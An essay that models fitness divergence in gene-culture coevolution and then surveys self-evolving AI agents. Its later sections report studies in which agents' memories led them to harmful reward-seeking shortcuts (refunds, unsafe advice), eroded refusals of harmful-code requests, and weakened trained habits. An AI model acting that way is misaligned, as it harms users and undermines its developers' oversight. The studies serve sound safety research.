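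An earlier version of the forecast has done poorly so far. In a working paper whose abstract appears in First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up*, Collins and Oliver Richards proposed that a then-recent rise in developed countries' birth rates was the start of a broad recovery. The United States has since recorded its lowest birth rate ever. World fertility in 2026 is already close to the level that Collins and Page forecast for the end of the century, although they warned that cultural change could delay or hasten the recovery.

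A recovery also depends on whether children from large families go on to have large families. Suppose every couple in a religious community raises four children. The community doubles each generation if all the children stay and keep its customs, but it doesn't grow if half of them leave. The evidence is mixed. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that in France the link between a woman's family size and her parents' family size halved between women born in the late 1920s and those born in the 1960s. Most earlier studies of other developed countries had found that the link was stable or growing.

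*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models how fertility can fall and then recover. People inherit preferences from their parents but can take up a way of life only if they have seen someone live it. Fertility can therefore stay high even where many people would prefer small families, because they have never seen anyone live that way. Once a few people adopt a low-fertility way of life, it spreads quickly to everyone who finds it attractive, and births fall sharply. The people who still have large families then contribute more children to each generation, many of whom share their preferences, and births slowly recover.

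Fertility may not recover if new ways of life keep appearing. People whose parents resisted one alternative to having children, such as a career that leaves no time for them, may have no resistance to the next. Kolk and colleagues conclude that low fertility could then persist, because culture would keep producing new alternatives before selection had finished responding to the old ones. In that case, the difference in speed between culture and selection would explain why low fertility lasts, even if something else explains why it began.

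## What mathematical models say about relative speed

In a mathematical model, unlike in human history, a researcher can change how fast learners learn and leave everything else alone, or keep the speed the same and change what they pursue. Researchers can use such models to check whether a conclusion about speed follows from its premises, but not to estimate how large a departure from fitness will be, because the models are far simpler than any real population.

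### Speed and target in one formula

The following formula is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a single number describes a behaviour, such as how much sweet food an animal eats. Genes give a newborn the value *g*, fitness is highest at *f*, and learning moves behaviour towards the inner target *m*. After *n* learning steps, learning has covered a share

*p* = 1 − exp(−*an*)

of the distance from *g* to *m*, where *a* sets how much each step achieves. The remaining distance from the optimum, ignoring its sign, is

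(1 − *p*)(*f* − *g*) + *p*(*f* − *m*).

Faster learning takes an animal further from the optimum when its genes are right and its target is wrong, but closer when its target is right and its genes are wrong. Let *a* be 0.01. With the right genes and the wrong target (*g* = *f* = 0, *m* = 2), an animal that takes ten learning steps ends up 0.19 from the optimum, and one that takes 500 steps ends up 1.99 away. With the right target and the wrong genes (*m* = *f* = 0, *g* = 2), the distance is 1.81 after ten steps and 0.01 after 500.

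Speed also stops mattering once behaviour has reached the target. An animal that takes 5,000 learning steps ends up almost exactly where it was after 500, so a huge speed ratio may do no more harm than a fairly large one.

If the genetic starting point and the learning target are on opposite sides of the optimum, a moderate learning speed is best. With *g* = −1, *f* = 0 and *m* = 2, behaviour passes through the optimum after about 40 steps, and by 500 steps it is nearly 2 away on the other side. Learning improves the animal's fitness over the first 40 steps, so someone who observed only those steps would miss the later decline.

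### When the optimum moves

The formula treats the best behaviour as fixed, but people change their own surroundings, and so change which behaviour promotes fitness. Biologists have a standard model of a moving optimum, which they mostly use to study climate change. Lynch and Lande (1993) analysed it, and Bürger and Lynch (1995) extended the analysis. Bürger and Krall (2004) explain in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments* that the best value of a trait rises by *k* in every generation, and selection closes a share *r* of the gap between the population's average and the best value. This share is larger when the population has more inherited variation in the trait.

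If the gap is *L* in one generation, it is (1 − *r*)*L* + *k* in the next. It stops growing when selection closes as much as the optimum's movement opens, which happens at

*L* = *k*/*r*.

From then on the population keeps pace with the optimum but stays behind it. Fitness falls away from the optimum along a bell-shaped curve, so the lag reduces the logarithm of average fitness by

*L*²/(2*V*) = *k*²/(2*r*²*V*),

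where a larger *V* means a wider, more forgiving curve. Suppose *r* is 0.02 and *V* is 20. An optimum that moves 0.01 per generation produces a lag of 0.5 and a cost of 0.006, which is less than 1 percent of fitness. At 0.1 per generation the lag is 5 and the cost 0.625, which cuts average fitness by about 46 percent. Conditions that change ten times as fast do a hundred times as much damage on this logarithmic scale.

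This is the clearest case in which relative speed predicts a loss of fitness, because *k*/*r* compares the speed of change with the speed of correction. But *k* measures how far the fitness optimum moves in one generation, not how much people learn in that time.

Above a critical value of *k*, the population can't replace itself. In the example, that value is about 0.1 if each individual has two offspring before selection acts. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, conclude that populations can rarely sustain genetic change faster than 0.1 standard deviations of a trait per generation. For men's height, that would be roughly seven millimetres. They regard the figure as a rule of thumb, and faster change is possible for a short time, though with heavy losses. During one drought, average beak size in a population of Darwin's finches increased by 0.66 standard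 deviations, and 85 percent of the birds died.

The lag also takes time to build. With *r* at 0.02, it reaches half its final size after 34 generations. After eight generations, about as long as fertility has been falling, it would be only 15 percent. If culture has recently begun to move the optimum steadily, most of the loss of fitness is still to come.

Learning can increase *k* by changing a population's surroundings, but it can also protect the population from a change that has already begun. Kopp and Matuszewski describe a version of the model in which individuals adjust to new conditions during their lives. If these adjustments cover 80 percent of every shift in the optimum, genetic evolution has to make up only 0.02 per generation instead of 0.1. The lag falls from 5 to 1, and the loss of fitness falls from 0.625 to 0.025. Genetic evolution is then slower because learning has already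 covered most of each shift. The benefit can disappear if the ability to adjust itself greatly reduces fitness.

The outcome also depends on what individuals respond to. Dutch great tits lay their eggs earlier in warm springs, which helps them raise chicks when caterpillars are most plentiful. A study by Gienapp and colleagues, which Kopp and Matuszewski discuss, predicts that global warming will still open a gap between the laying date and the best date. The birds can adjust within a single year, but they respond to temperature, which is only an indirect sign of when the caterpillars will come, so a quicker response to it would not close the gap.

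Faster correction by selection isn't always an advantage either. If the optimum jumps about at random, a population that follows it is always adapted to the previous generation's conditions. Bürger and Krall report a result by Charlesworth on when extra genetic variation, which lets a population evolve faster, raises expected log fitness. It does so only if

*V*θ/*V*S > 2(1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*),

where *V*θ is the variance of the optimum, *V*S measures how forgiving selection is and *c* is the correlation between the optimum in one generation and the next. If successive generations are unrelated, the variance of the optimum must be more than twice *V*S. If the correlation is 0.9, a little over a tenth of *V*S is enough. Quick correction therefore helps against a lasting trend but can do harm against a fashion that soon reverses.

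### A model with two speeds

In the moving-optimum model, the modeller sets how fast the optimum moves, and the population doesn't affect it. In *On meme-gene coevolution*, Bull, Holland and Blackmore (2000) instead let a population of genes and a population of memes evolve together, and varied how fast the memes evolved. They used NKCS, a general model of interacting species.

Each population has 64 elements (*N*), and each element is either on or off. An element's contribution to its population's fitness depends on its own state, the states of *K* other elements in the same population and the states of *C* elements in the other population. Each element has a table of random numbers between 0 and 1 that gives its contribution for every combination of these states. If *K* and *C* are both 1, for example, each table has eight entries. The population's fitness is the average of its 64 contributions,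 so a random arrangement scores about 0.5. The last parameter, *S*, is the number of other populations each one interacts with, which is one here.

In each generation, a population flips one element at random and keeps the change if it raises fitness, given the current state of the other population. Bull and colleagues added a speed ratio, *T*, which is the number of meme generations per gene generation. They ran the model for 5,000 gene generations and averaged 100 runs for each combination of settings.

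When the coupling, *C*, was no more than about 2, the memes' relative speed made no significant difference, and both populations evolved well. With stronger coupling, memes began to harm genes even when the memes evolved 30 times more slowly. The harm grew as the memes sped up, and when they evolved about ten times as fast as the genes, genetic evolution effectively stopped. With strong coupling, the genes then did no better than a random walk. The memes did better as their speed rose from about a tenth of the genes' speed to 30 times the genes' speed, but not outside that range.

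This happens because the tables are random. Each gene depends on *C* memes, so each meme affects *C* genes on average. When a meme flips, the contributions of those genes change to unrelated random values. If the genes are already well arranged, the new values will usually be worse, and the genes need time to adapt again. Fast memes flip again before the genes have adapted, whereas the genes change slowly enough for the memes to reach a good arrangement between changes.

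This result supports speed as an explanation because the model doesn't assume that memes and genes are opposed, only that what makes a meme succeed is unrelated to what makes a gene succeed. Under that assumption, if culture strongly affects fitness, speed can be enough to cause a large loss of fitness.

Bull and colleagues then let the genes block, with probability *β*, any change that would benefit the memes but harm the genes. When the genes blocked nearly all such changes, they did about as well as under weak coupling, and meme evolution faltered. Blocking about half of the changes helped the genes when memes evolved slowly, but helped much less when memes evolved fast. At high meme speeds, the genes gained a lasting benefit only when *β* was above about 0.7.

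A rough count suggests why a defence against harmful memes must improve as culture speeds up. Suppose memes would cause *h* harmful changes per gene generation if nothing blocked them. A defence that blocks a fraction *β* of these changes lets *h*(1 − *β*) through. If *h* rises tenfold, the defence must block 90 percent of the changes to keep the number that get through at the original *h*. The paper suggests that large human brains may have evolved partly to screen out harmful memes, but this is speculation, because the model does not include brains and gives screening no fitness penalty.

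The model has serious limits when applied to human culture. Because its tables are random, a new meme is as likely to disrupt good genes as a random change would be. Much real culture benefits both memes and genes, since a better fishing net helps the people who copy it to feed their children. Taken literally, the model also predicts that human genes stopped adapting once culture changed ten times faster than they did. Measured cultural change is well past that point, yet the ability to digest milk in adulthood still spread. Either most genes are only weakly coupled to culture, or culture tends to support genetic fitness more than the model assumes.

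The moment when memes overtake genes also has no special importance in the model, since the harm starts long before. The result isn't specific to culture either. The two populations follow the same rules, so if we swapped their labels, fast genes would harm slow memes. Bull and colleagues note that their organisms can't learn during their lives. They think such learning might let genes keep up with memes, but warn that learning by imitation could make matters worse by helping more memes spread.

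Another limit of the model is that its memes lose nothing when genes do badly, although real memes need living people to carry them. Kvasnička's *Replicator theory of coevolution of genes and memes* instead applies selection to pairs, each made up of a gene and a meme. A meme can pass only from a fitter pair to a less fit one, which then adapts the meme to its own gene. A meme that badly harmed its partner gene would therefore have trouble spreading, however quickly memes changed.

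### Learning that guides selection and learning that hides from it

Fast learning can also help evolution. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) models an organism whose brain has 20 possible connections and which gains fitness only if all 20 are right. There are about a million (2²⁰) arrangements, and one with 19 correct connections is no fitter than one with none, so selection cannot build on partial progress. In the simulation, evolution without learning never found the correct arrangement.

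The model then lets genes leave some connections as switches, which the organism sets by trying random combinations during its life. An organism with the right genes and only a few switches has a fair chance of finding the right arrangement, so selection can favour it, and its descendants can inherit more of the answer. With learning, evolution succeeded after producing far fewer organisms than a blind search would need. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Learning changes only which genes do well, and what is learned doesn't have to enter the genes.

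As another illustration of how the speed of learning matters, suppose an organism has *q* switches, all its other connections are right, and it makes *t* trials in its life. Its chance of finding the right arrangement is 1 − (1 − 2⁻*q*)*ᵗ*.

| Connections left to learning | Chance of success in 20 trials | Chance of success in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 93% | Almost 100% |
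| 10 | 2% | 62% |
| 20 | 0.002% | 0.1% |

With 1,000 trials per lifetime, an organism that inherits half the answer usually learns the rest, so selection can favor it early on. But an organism with only three switches left to learn then does as well as one born with the whole answer, so selection doesn't favor replacing those last switches with genes. Hinton and Nowlan saw this in their run, where selection for fixing the last few switches genetically was very weak. In 1997 Mayley called this second influence the hiding effect, because learning hides genetic differences from selection. Researchers have since found that learning can speed up or slow down genetic evolution, depending on the shape of the fitness function and how organisms learn.

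Fast learning that barely reduces an organism's number of offspring hides more genetic differences from selection than slow learning that reduces it a lot. *No Pain, No Gain* (Mayley, 1996) sets out conditions under which genes come to specify a trait that organisms once had to learn, and considers how much the ability to learn reduces their fitness. If every trial in the example reduced an organism's offspring by 1 percent, an organism with three switches would need eight trials on average and lose about 8 percent. Selection would then favour genes that supplied the rest of the answer.

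Organisms whose genetic differences are hidden by learning still do well as long as they learn the right thing, so hiding isn't itself fitness divergence. But it could make a later divergence harder to correct. In the formula at the start of this section, two animals whose genes differ by 1 but whose targets are the same will differ in behaviour by 1 − *p*, which is 0.90 after ten learning steps and less than 0.01 after 500. If both have learned nearly the same harmful behaviour, selection can hardly favour the one whose genes would have led to a less harmful one.

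Learning has the opposite effect on differences in their drives. Two animals whose targets differ by 1 will differ in behaviour by *p*, which is about 0.10 after ten steps and 0.99 after 500. Fast learning therefore exposes inherited differences in drives to selection while hiding differences in innate behaviour. It should help selection correct a bad drive if the population varies genetically in what it pursues, but if everyone inherits the same drive, selection can do little about it until a mutation arises.

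Learning may have both effects in a single population. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated organisms moment by moment in an artificial ecosystem, where the organisms' own decisions led to births and deaths. They studied one successful population and linked its long survival to the Baldwin effect and its eventual extinction to shielding, their term for when one part of an organism works well enough to protect faults in another from selection. One population can't show how often this happens, but it does show that learning can help for a long time before a weakness it shields from selection becomes fatal.

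All the benefits of learning in Hinton and Nowlan's model depend on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that the organism can recognise the right arrangement when it finds it. This means its inner target matches the selection criterion. An organism that mistook a different arrangement for the right one would be more likely to settle on it if it had more trials.

### When culture and genes want different things

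*How culture can guide evolution* (Best, 1999) replaced individual learning in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation with imitation. When culture and genes had the same target, the population reached it faster with imitation than with individual learning, but the genes absorbed the solution more slowly because culture seemed to store it. When the targets were opposite, culture was "no real match" for genetic evolution combined with individual learning unless imitation was extremely powerful.

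This seems to contradict Bull and colleagues, in whose model fast memes stopped genetic evolution altogether. One difference is that Best's model included individual learning, which was also fast and favored the same outcome as genetic selection, so imitation was not competing with slow genetic evolution alone. Best also found that the success of imitation depended heavily on the ratio of teachers to learners, which suggests that the number of people one teacher can reach matters as well as how often people learn.

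*Modeling the Evolution of Gene-Culture Divergence* (Marriott and Chebib, 2016) describes simulated agents that live more like people. They travel among food sites, where they can forage, breed, practise or exchange plans with another agent. An agent dies if it runs out of energy, and one with a surplus can reproduce if it breeds at the same site and time as a partner. Each agent's genome is a long route with an activity at each site, and short pieces of this route become its first daily plans at birth. The agent can later improve these plans through practice or learn plans from others, and each day it follows the plan expected to yield the most food for the least energy.

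Genes and culture diverged in two ways. On foraging they moved in the same direction, but plans improved much faster than genomes because an agent can revise a plan many times in its life. On breeding they moved in opposite directions. Genomes came to include a lot of time for it, since only agents that breed pass on their genes, while plans came to leave it out because it takes time away from collecting food. Efficient plans without breeding spread from agent to agent and produced a "culture of celibacy". In 21 of 100 runs, the population died out before day 5,000.

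These agents are a good example of a proxy drive. They need surplus energy to reproduce, so looking for efficient ways to get food is useful until the most efficient plan is one that never turns the surplus into offspring. Fast learning improved foraging and suppressed breeding in the same population, so speed alone can't explain the difference, but the agents' rule for choosing plans can, because it scores plans by energy, not offspring.

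The collapses show that culture can destroy the population that carries it, even though the culture is then lost too, which Best's result might lead us to doubt. They don't show how much speed contributed. In Marriott and Chebib's earlier model, agents always had the chance to reproduce, regardless of what they had learned, and no population collapsed in this way. Protecting reproduction from learned plans was evidently enough to prevent these collapses without slowing the learning.

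Other simulations keep the speed of learning fixed and change whom learners copy. Bullinaria, in *Memes in Artificial Life Simulations of Life History Evolution*, gave each individual room for 100 memes out of a possible 400, half of which raised fitness and half lowered it. An individual could copy at most 10 memes each year. When individuals copied others who had done well in fitness contests, bad memes at first accumulated and then became negligible after about 150,000 simulated years. When they copied people at random, bad memes took about twice as long to become negligible. When they copied only their parents, bad memes never accumulated in significant numbers.

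Bullinaria then gave every meme a separate "cultural fitness", unrelated to its effect on survival and reproduction, and let individuals copy whoever had the most of it. Bad memes with high cultural fitness could then persist indefinitely, with the maximum rate of copying unchanged. This agrees with the condition that a practice that reduces the number of children people have can spread if converts from outside the family make up for the missing children.

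Selection can also respond by changing how much individuals imitate. In one of Bullinaria's simulations, individuals could not discard bad memes, which built up until the inherited tendency to imitate collapsed. The bad memes then died with their carriers, imitation became worthwhile again, and the cycle restarted. Selection can therefore slow learning from others, although in this simulation it did so only after the damage was severe.

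Fast social learning can also leave fitness roughly unchanged. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers 1988) uses a thought experiment to show that natural selection can produce forms of cultural transmission that aren't adaptive. Imitators avoid the effort of learning for themselves, so they do well while they are rare. As they become common, fewer people check whether conditions have changed, and imitators increasingly copy outdated behaviour. They stop spreading when they do no better than people who learn alone, and then the population gains nothing from imitation. The argument assumes that genes change much more slowly than culture. In simulations without that assumption, feedback between genes and culture can make social learning beneficial.

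### When speed predicts a loss

The moving-optimum model and the simulations by Bull and colleagues best support the claim that relative speed predicts departure from fitness. In both, a population loses more fitness as change outpaces genetic correction. But the modellers built both so that the faster process would not serve the genes. In the moving-optimum model, the optimum moves away regardless of what the population does, and in the simulations, memes succeed or fail by a separate, random standard. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, learning and genetic selection favour the same outcome, and more learning makes evolution more successful.

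Learning speed should therefore predict fitness divergence among learners whose inner target is unrelated or opposed to the selection criterion, provided that what they learn strongly affects that criterion. Even then, the relationship need not be smooth. In Bull and colleagues' model, almost all the damage occurs as learning speed rises from a thirtieth of the genes' speed to ten times it. A comparison of two populations with speed ratios of 50 and 100,000, both above that range, might therefore find no difference. A fair test would compare speeds on both sides of the range, and researchers would need to know what the learners pursue to predict the direction of the effect.

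Marriott and Chebib's simulated world would suit such a test. An experimenter could have agents exchange plans less often, while still choosing them by energy, and see whether fewer populations died out. The experimenter could then restore the original speed and have agents choose plans by expected offspring. If the target matters as the formula implies, the second change should prevent the culture of celibacy, and faster exchange should then spread plans that include breeding.

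## How much one agent can change between selection steps

In an artificial loop, the designer decides how long agents learn before selection first acts on them, and whether they keep what they learn from one task to the next. The second decision matters as much as the first, because in some published systems an agent works through 200 tasks between selection steps and ends up unchanged.

### Counting learning steps in real systems

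Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model little time to drift between corrections. A language model attempts a batch of problems, software scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model then starts the next batch with new weights and an empty context. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran one such method, Absolute-Zero, for 200 updates in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In Absolute-Zero, a single model sets itself coding problems and learns from trying to solve them. If a batch contained 1,000 attempts, the speed ratio would be 1,000 attempts per update, but no attempt would build on another.

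Evolutionary loops around a fixed model correct their agents less often. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 80 iterations, producing one new coding agent in each. Each agent first attempted 10 tasks from SWE-bench, which contains real programming problems from public software projects. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more. Agents that solved over 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranked among the best two in the archive attempted another 140. A run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The system worked on two new agents at a time, so no line of descent could be much longer than 40 generations.

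The speed ratio, counted in tasks, is therefore between 10 and 200. But the agent's context starts over with each task, so it learns only within a single task. The outer loop did lengthen that learning. One of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent was a check for answers that were empty or altered only test files. When an answer failed the check, the agent tried again with a note on why earlier attempts had failed, up to three attempts in total.

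Selection in this system is also fairly gentle. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + exp(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *α* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to be a parent as one that solves a fifth, if neither has any such children. Once the better agent has nine, the two are about equally likely. A loop like this would be slow to get rid of a bad habit. But a version that always chose the best agent reached only 39.7 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0 percent for the standard version, so stricter selection has a price.

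AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, evolves programs instead of agents. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain that a user marks the parts of a program that may change and supplies a function that scores the result. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls this the "fitness function". Language models propose edits, and the system stores promising programs in a database for further editing. A search needs only thousands of model samples, whereas an earlier system, FunSearch, used millions. AlphaEvolve can therefore use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate one program, although some scoring functions take only seconds.

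The language model in AlphaEvolve learns in context, because its prompt contains earlier programs and their scores. However, the loop selects among the programs rather than among models, and most of the programs don't learn. The main exception is a program that is itself a search algorithm, which improves a solution within a fixed computing budget. Its speed ratio could be enormous, but if it searches for whatever raises the user's score, more steps should only help.

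Later systems keep much the same structure. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies the same approach to a problem about matrices and contrasts this approach with TTT-Discover, which adapts the model's weights to the problem. The outer loop can also be quick. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's cache, work that had previously taken people months.

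Two other successors give agents more to carry forward. In the hyperagent system, the part of the agent that writes new agents can read the whole archive of earlier agents and their results. Zhang and colleagues found that this part developed a persistent memory that made it better at making new agents, and that such improvements carried over from reviewing papers and designing robot rewards to grading mathematics. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. It can change them several times before anyone scores it, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine tools change between generations and the new agent must then pass a test.

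The longest run of work between corrections in which each step builds on earlier ones is thus a better guide to how far an agent can drift than the total amount of work.

| System | Work between corrections | Longest run that builds on itself |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with an illustrative batch | 1,000 attempts | One attempt |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 10, 60 or 200 tasks | One task |
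| The same loop, if agents kept notes | 10, 60 or 200 tasks | All the tasks |
| A simulated service agent in Shao and colleagues | 100 rounds, with no selection | 100 rounds |

An agent that keeps notes over a long working period comes closest to the conditions under which Pope would expect the human case to repeat, because it learns for a long time without intervention from the outer loop.

### Bits of selection and bits of memory

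Another way to compare the loops is by how much information each can add to an agent. The following numbers are illustrative. If a loop keeps the best 10 of 100 agents, the fact that an agent survived tells us only that it was in the top tenth. That is worth at most

log₂(100/10) ≈ 3.3 bits

per survivor. Now suppose the agent has written a note of 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. If each token carries 4 bits beyond what a reader could have predicted, the note contains 8,000 bits, about 2,400 times as much as the selection step.

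This greatly overstates how much the agent has learned. Most of the note may record things that never affect the agent's behaviour again, such as the name of a file in a finished project. Some of it may be advice the model would have followed anyway. A 500-token note explaining that customers like refunds may change only the decision whether to offer one. A note can also be about anything, whereas the bits from selection all concern the score.

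The comparison can also understate how much information the outer loop supplies. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a separate model reads the parent's logs, its failed answer and the private tests that the answer failed, then proposes an improvement. Each new agent can therefore receive far more information about the selection criterion than the choice of its parent alone provides. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no sign that agents had memorised the tests.

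The number of bits also doesn't indicate how much harm learning can do, because a single wrong lesson may do a lot of harm. A more useful measure is how much an agent's behaviour changes between identical tests given before and after it gains experience.

### Learners that an outer loop has trained to learn

RL² (Yan Duan and colleagues, 2016) is an early example of the kind of learner Clune describes, whose weights stay fixed while it learns. The network received each new observation with its previous action and reward, and kept its internal state through several attempts at the same task. The outer loop adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over those attempts. Trying an unfamiliar option early could therefore raise that total if what the network learned helped it later.

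In 2023 DeepMind applied this approach on a much larger scale with AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. AdA learned unfamiliar tasks within minutes, about as quickly as human players. Fast learning helped RL² and AdA because the outer loop trained each agent on the reward it collected while learning, so what the inner loop learned to pursue closely matched what the outer loop rewarded, at least on the training tasks.

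Language models can learn from rewards in a similar way, but the reward in their input may have nothing to do with how anyone trained or selected them. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, use a simple form of this in-context reinforcement learning. In round *r* the model makes a decision *d*ᵣ and the environment returns a result and reward *R*ᵣ. Software adds both to the history *H*, so that

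*H*ᵣ = *H*ᵣ₋₁ ∪ {(*d*ᵣ, *R*ᵣ)},

and the model reads this history before its next decision.

More elaborate systems also learn what to remember. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li et al., 2026) surveys many of them. An agent using Reflexion explains its own mistakes and stores the explanations. Memory-R1 uses reinforcement learning to train the decisions to add, change or delete an entry. DarwinMem, designed for agents that operate graphical interfaces, keeps a pool of memories and lets the fittest survive, without changing the model's weights. This selection happens inside the inner loop, so an agent's memories could go through many rounds of selection before the agent itself goes through one.

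### Drift in an agent that remembers

Shao and colleagues tested whether memory alone can change how a model behaves. They hand-wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and tried them on seven models. Each case gave the model a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each chose actions that had done well in the past but harmed the user or the business in over 60 percent of cases. Without the memories, no model ever did this. In one example, calm reassurance had worked well in the record, and Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a user who had been shot to take deep breaths.

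The researchers chose memories that pointed to a harmful shortcut, so the contrast with zero shows that models readily follow such a record, but not how often an agent would build one up by itself. GPT-5 followed these memories least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often, so susceptibility to bad memories doesn't simply fall as models become more capable. Newer models may behave differently.

In another test, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B produce its own memories by working on SWE-bench for three rounds and distilling strategies from its attempts. They then gave it requests for harmful code. The strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4 to 54.4 percent and raised the share of requests for which it successfully wrote the harmful code from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter of requests.

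This is better evidence of drift, because the agent was learning to fix software and nobody had tried to make it less safe. But it doesn't show which part of the memory was responsible. Any long block of coding advice might lead a model to treat a harmful request as an ordinary programming job. A test with advice of the same length written by someone else would help separate the effect of the agent's own experience from the effect of a longer prompt.

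An agent's behavior can change abruptly between selection steps. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds between customers and a service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B, and gave it 10 test requests after every 10 rounds. Its rate of safe behavior held steady until round 60, then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Each test request accounts for 10 percentage points, so the curve is coarse, but the logs do show a plausible cause. A count of learning steps would have missed it, because it would give that round the same weight as each of the first 50, which had little effect.

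Self-training had a more gradual effect. When Shao and colleagues tested models during the 200 updates of Absolute-Zero, the models' resistance to harmful requests declined bit by bit. This makes sense if each update changes the weights only slightly, whereas a single sentence in memory can apply to every later request.

An agent can store its mistakes in tools as well as notes. In 25 test cases, Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task for which they might write a tool, then a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, the second task went wrong in an average of 65.5 percent of cases, either because the stored tool was unsafe or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. This average alone doesn't show that reuse caused the failures, because an agent that wrote new code for the second task might have made the same mistakes.

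### Remedies for memory drift

The simplest remedy Shao and colleagues tried was to tell the agent that its memories were only for reference and that it must decide for itself. The coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, and its rate of successfully producing harmful code fell from 20.6 to 13.1 percent. In the hand-written cases, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. The instruction undid between a quarter and two fifths of the damage, a good result for two sentences, but most of the problem remained.

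Lam and colleagues distinguish two kinds of drift in memory. In semantic drift, the agent distorts facts as it summarises its own summaries. "The client prefers email for invoices" might become "the client prefers email", and later "don't phone the client". In procedural drift, the agent reinforces a poor way of working, as the service agent did with refunds. They propose checking new memories for consistency before the agent stores them, anchoring them to records it can't rewrite, controlling access and letting old entries fade. They argue for this framework by formal analysis and don't measure drift in working agents.

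The proposal to let memories fade has a weakness that the refund example brings out. An entry's relevance is

*w* = exp(−(*t*/*η*)*ᵏ*),

where *t* is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved it, *η* sets how fast it fades and *k* sets the shape of the decline. The agent discards entries whose relevance falls below a threshold. With *η* at 100 turns and *k* at 1, an entry that goes unused for 100 turns falls to 0.37. An entry that the agent uses every 10 turns never falls below 0.90. A bad habit is the kind of memory an agent is likely to use often, so it would stay fresh while harmless old facts disappeared. The remedy should work much better against outdated information than against procedural drift.

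Filtering memories by results has a similar problem, because it would keep unsafe shortcuts that raise the score. Erasing the memory is more reliable, though it also deletes everything useful the agent has learned. In the hand-written cases, the models behaved safely without the memory and their weights hadn't changed, so erasing it should restore the original behaviour. Drifted weights are harder to correct. Further safety training of one Absolute-Zero model raised its rate of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original rate.

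Not every self-improving system shows this kind of drift. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents from their main Darwin Gödel Machine runs. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 percent of the tasks in Polyglot, a coding test it had not been run on before, compared with 14.2 percent for the first agent. These agents carried nothing from one task to the next, so the results offer only limited reassurance about memory.

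### Whether drift lowers the score

Most of these experiments measure departure from what designers want, and the behaviour often moves towards higher reward. The service agent that hands out refunds would be among the fittest if an outer loop selected agents by customer ratings, but it would have diverged from the criterion if the loop selected by profit. The coding agent's reduced tendency to refuse harmful requests wouldn't affect its selection in a loop that scored only SWE-bench tasks, because none of those tasks involves writing harmful code.

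An outer loop can also reduce refusals without any learning inside the agent. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, which searches for better ways to organise calls to a model, and scored each arrangement on ordinary programming problems. After 20 iterations, the refusal rate for harmful code had dropped from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The winning arrangement wrote three answers and tended to choose the most detailed, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous. Selection itself caused this drop, so a fall in refusals does not show that learning is changing the agent faster than selection can act.

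The experiment by Han and colleagues comes closer to fitness divergence. Their agents solved mathematics problems either with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7 units from their score, or by direct reasoning, which deducted 0.2. A correct answer added 1.2 units on a simple problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore raises the expected score on a simple problem only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points, compared with 10 points on a hard problem. A good learner would skip the tool on simple problems and keep using it on hard ones.

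The experiment tested GPT-4.1-mini and three versions of Qwen3-4B: the base model, one trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses (DPO), and one trained with rewards for correct answers and for using the tool (GRPO). In round *r*, a model worked on *r* simple problems before attempting the hard ones. The table compares round 0, with no simple problems, and round 5. The net reward is calculated from the reported rates and the environment's prices.

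| Model | Tool use on hard problems | Correct answers on hard problems | Net reward per hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% | 2.31 → 2.19 |
| Qwen3-4B, DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% | 2.62 → 2.11 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% | 2.47 → 1.97 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% | 1.13 → 0.84 |

After a few rounds of in-context learning, all four models earned less reward on hard problems than they would have without it. The two versions with extra training lost the most and finished with fewer correct answers than the base model. In-context learning weakened a habit that training had instilled, without changing any weights, even though keeping the habit would have earned more reward.

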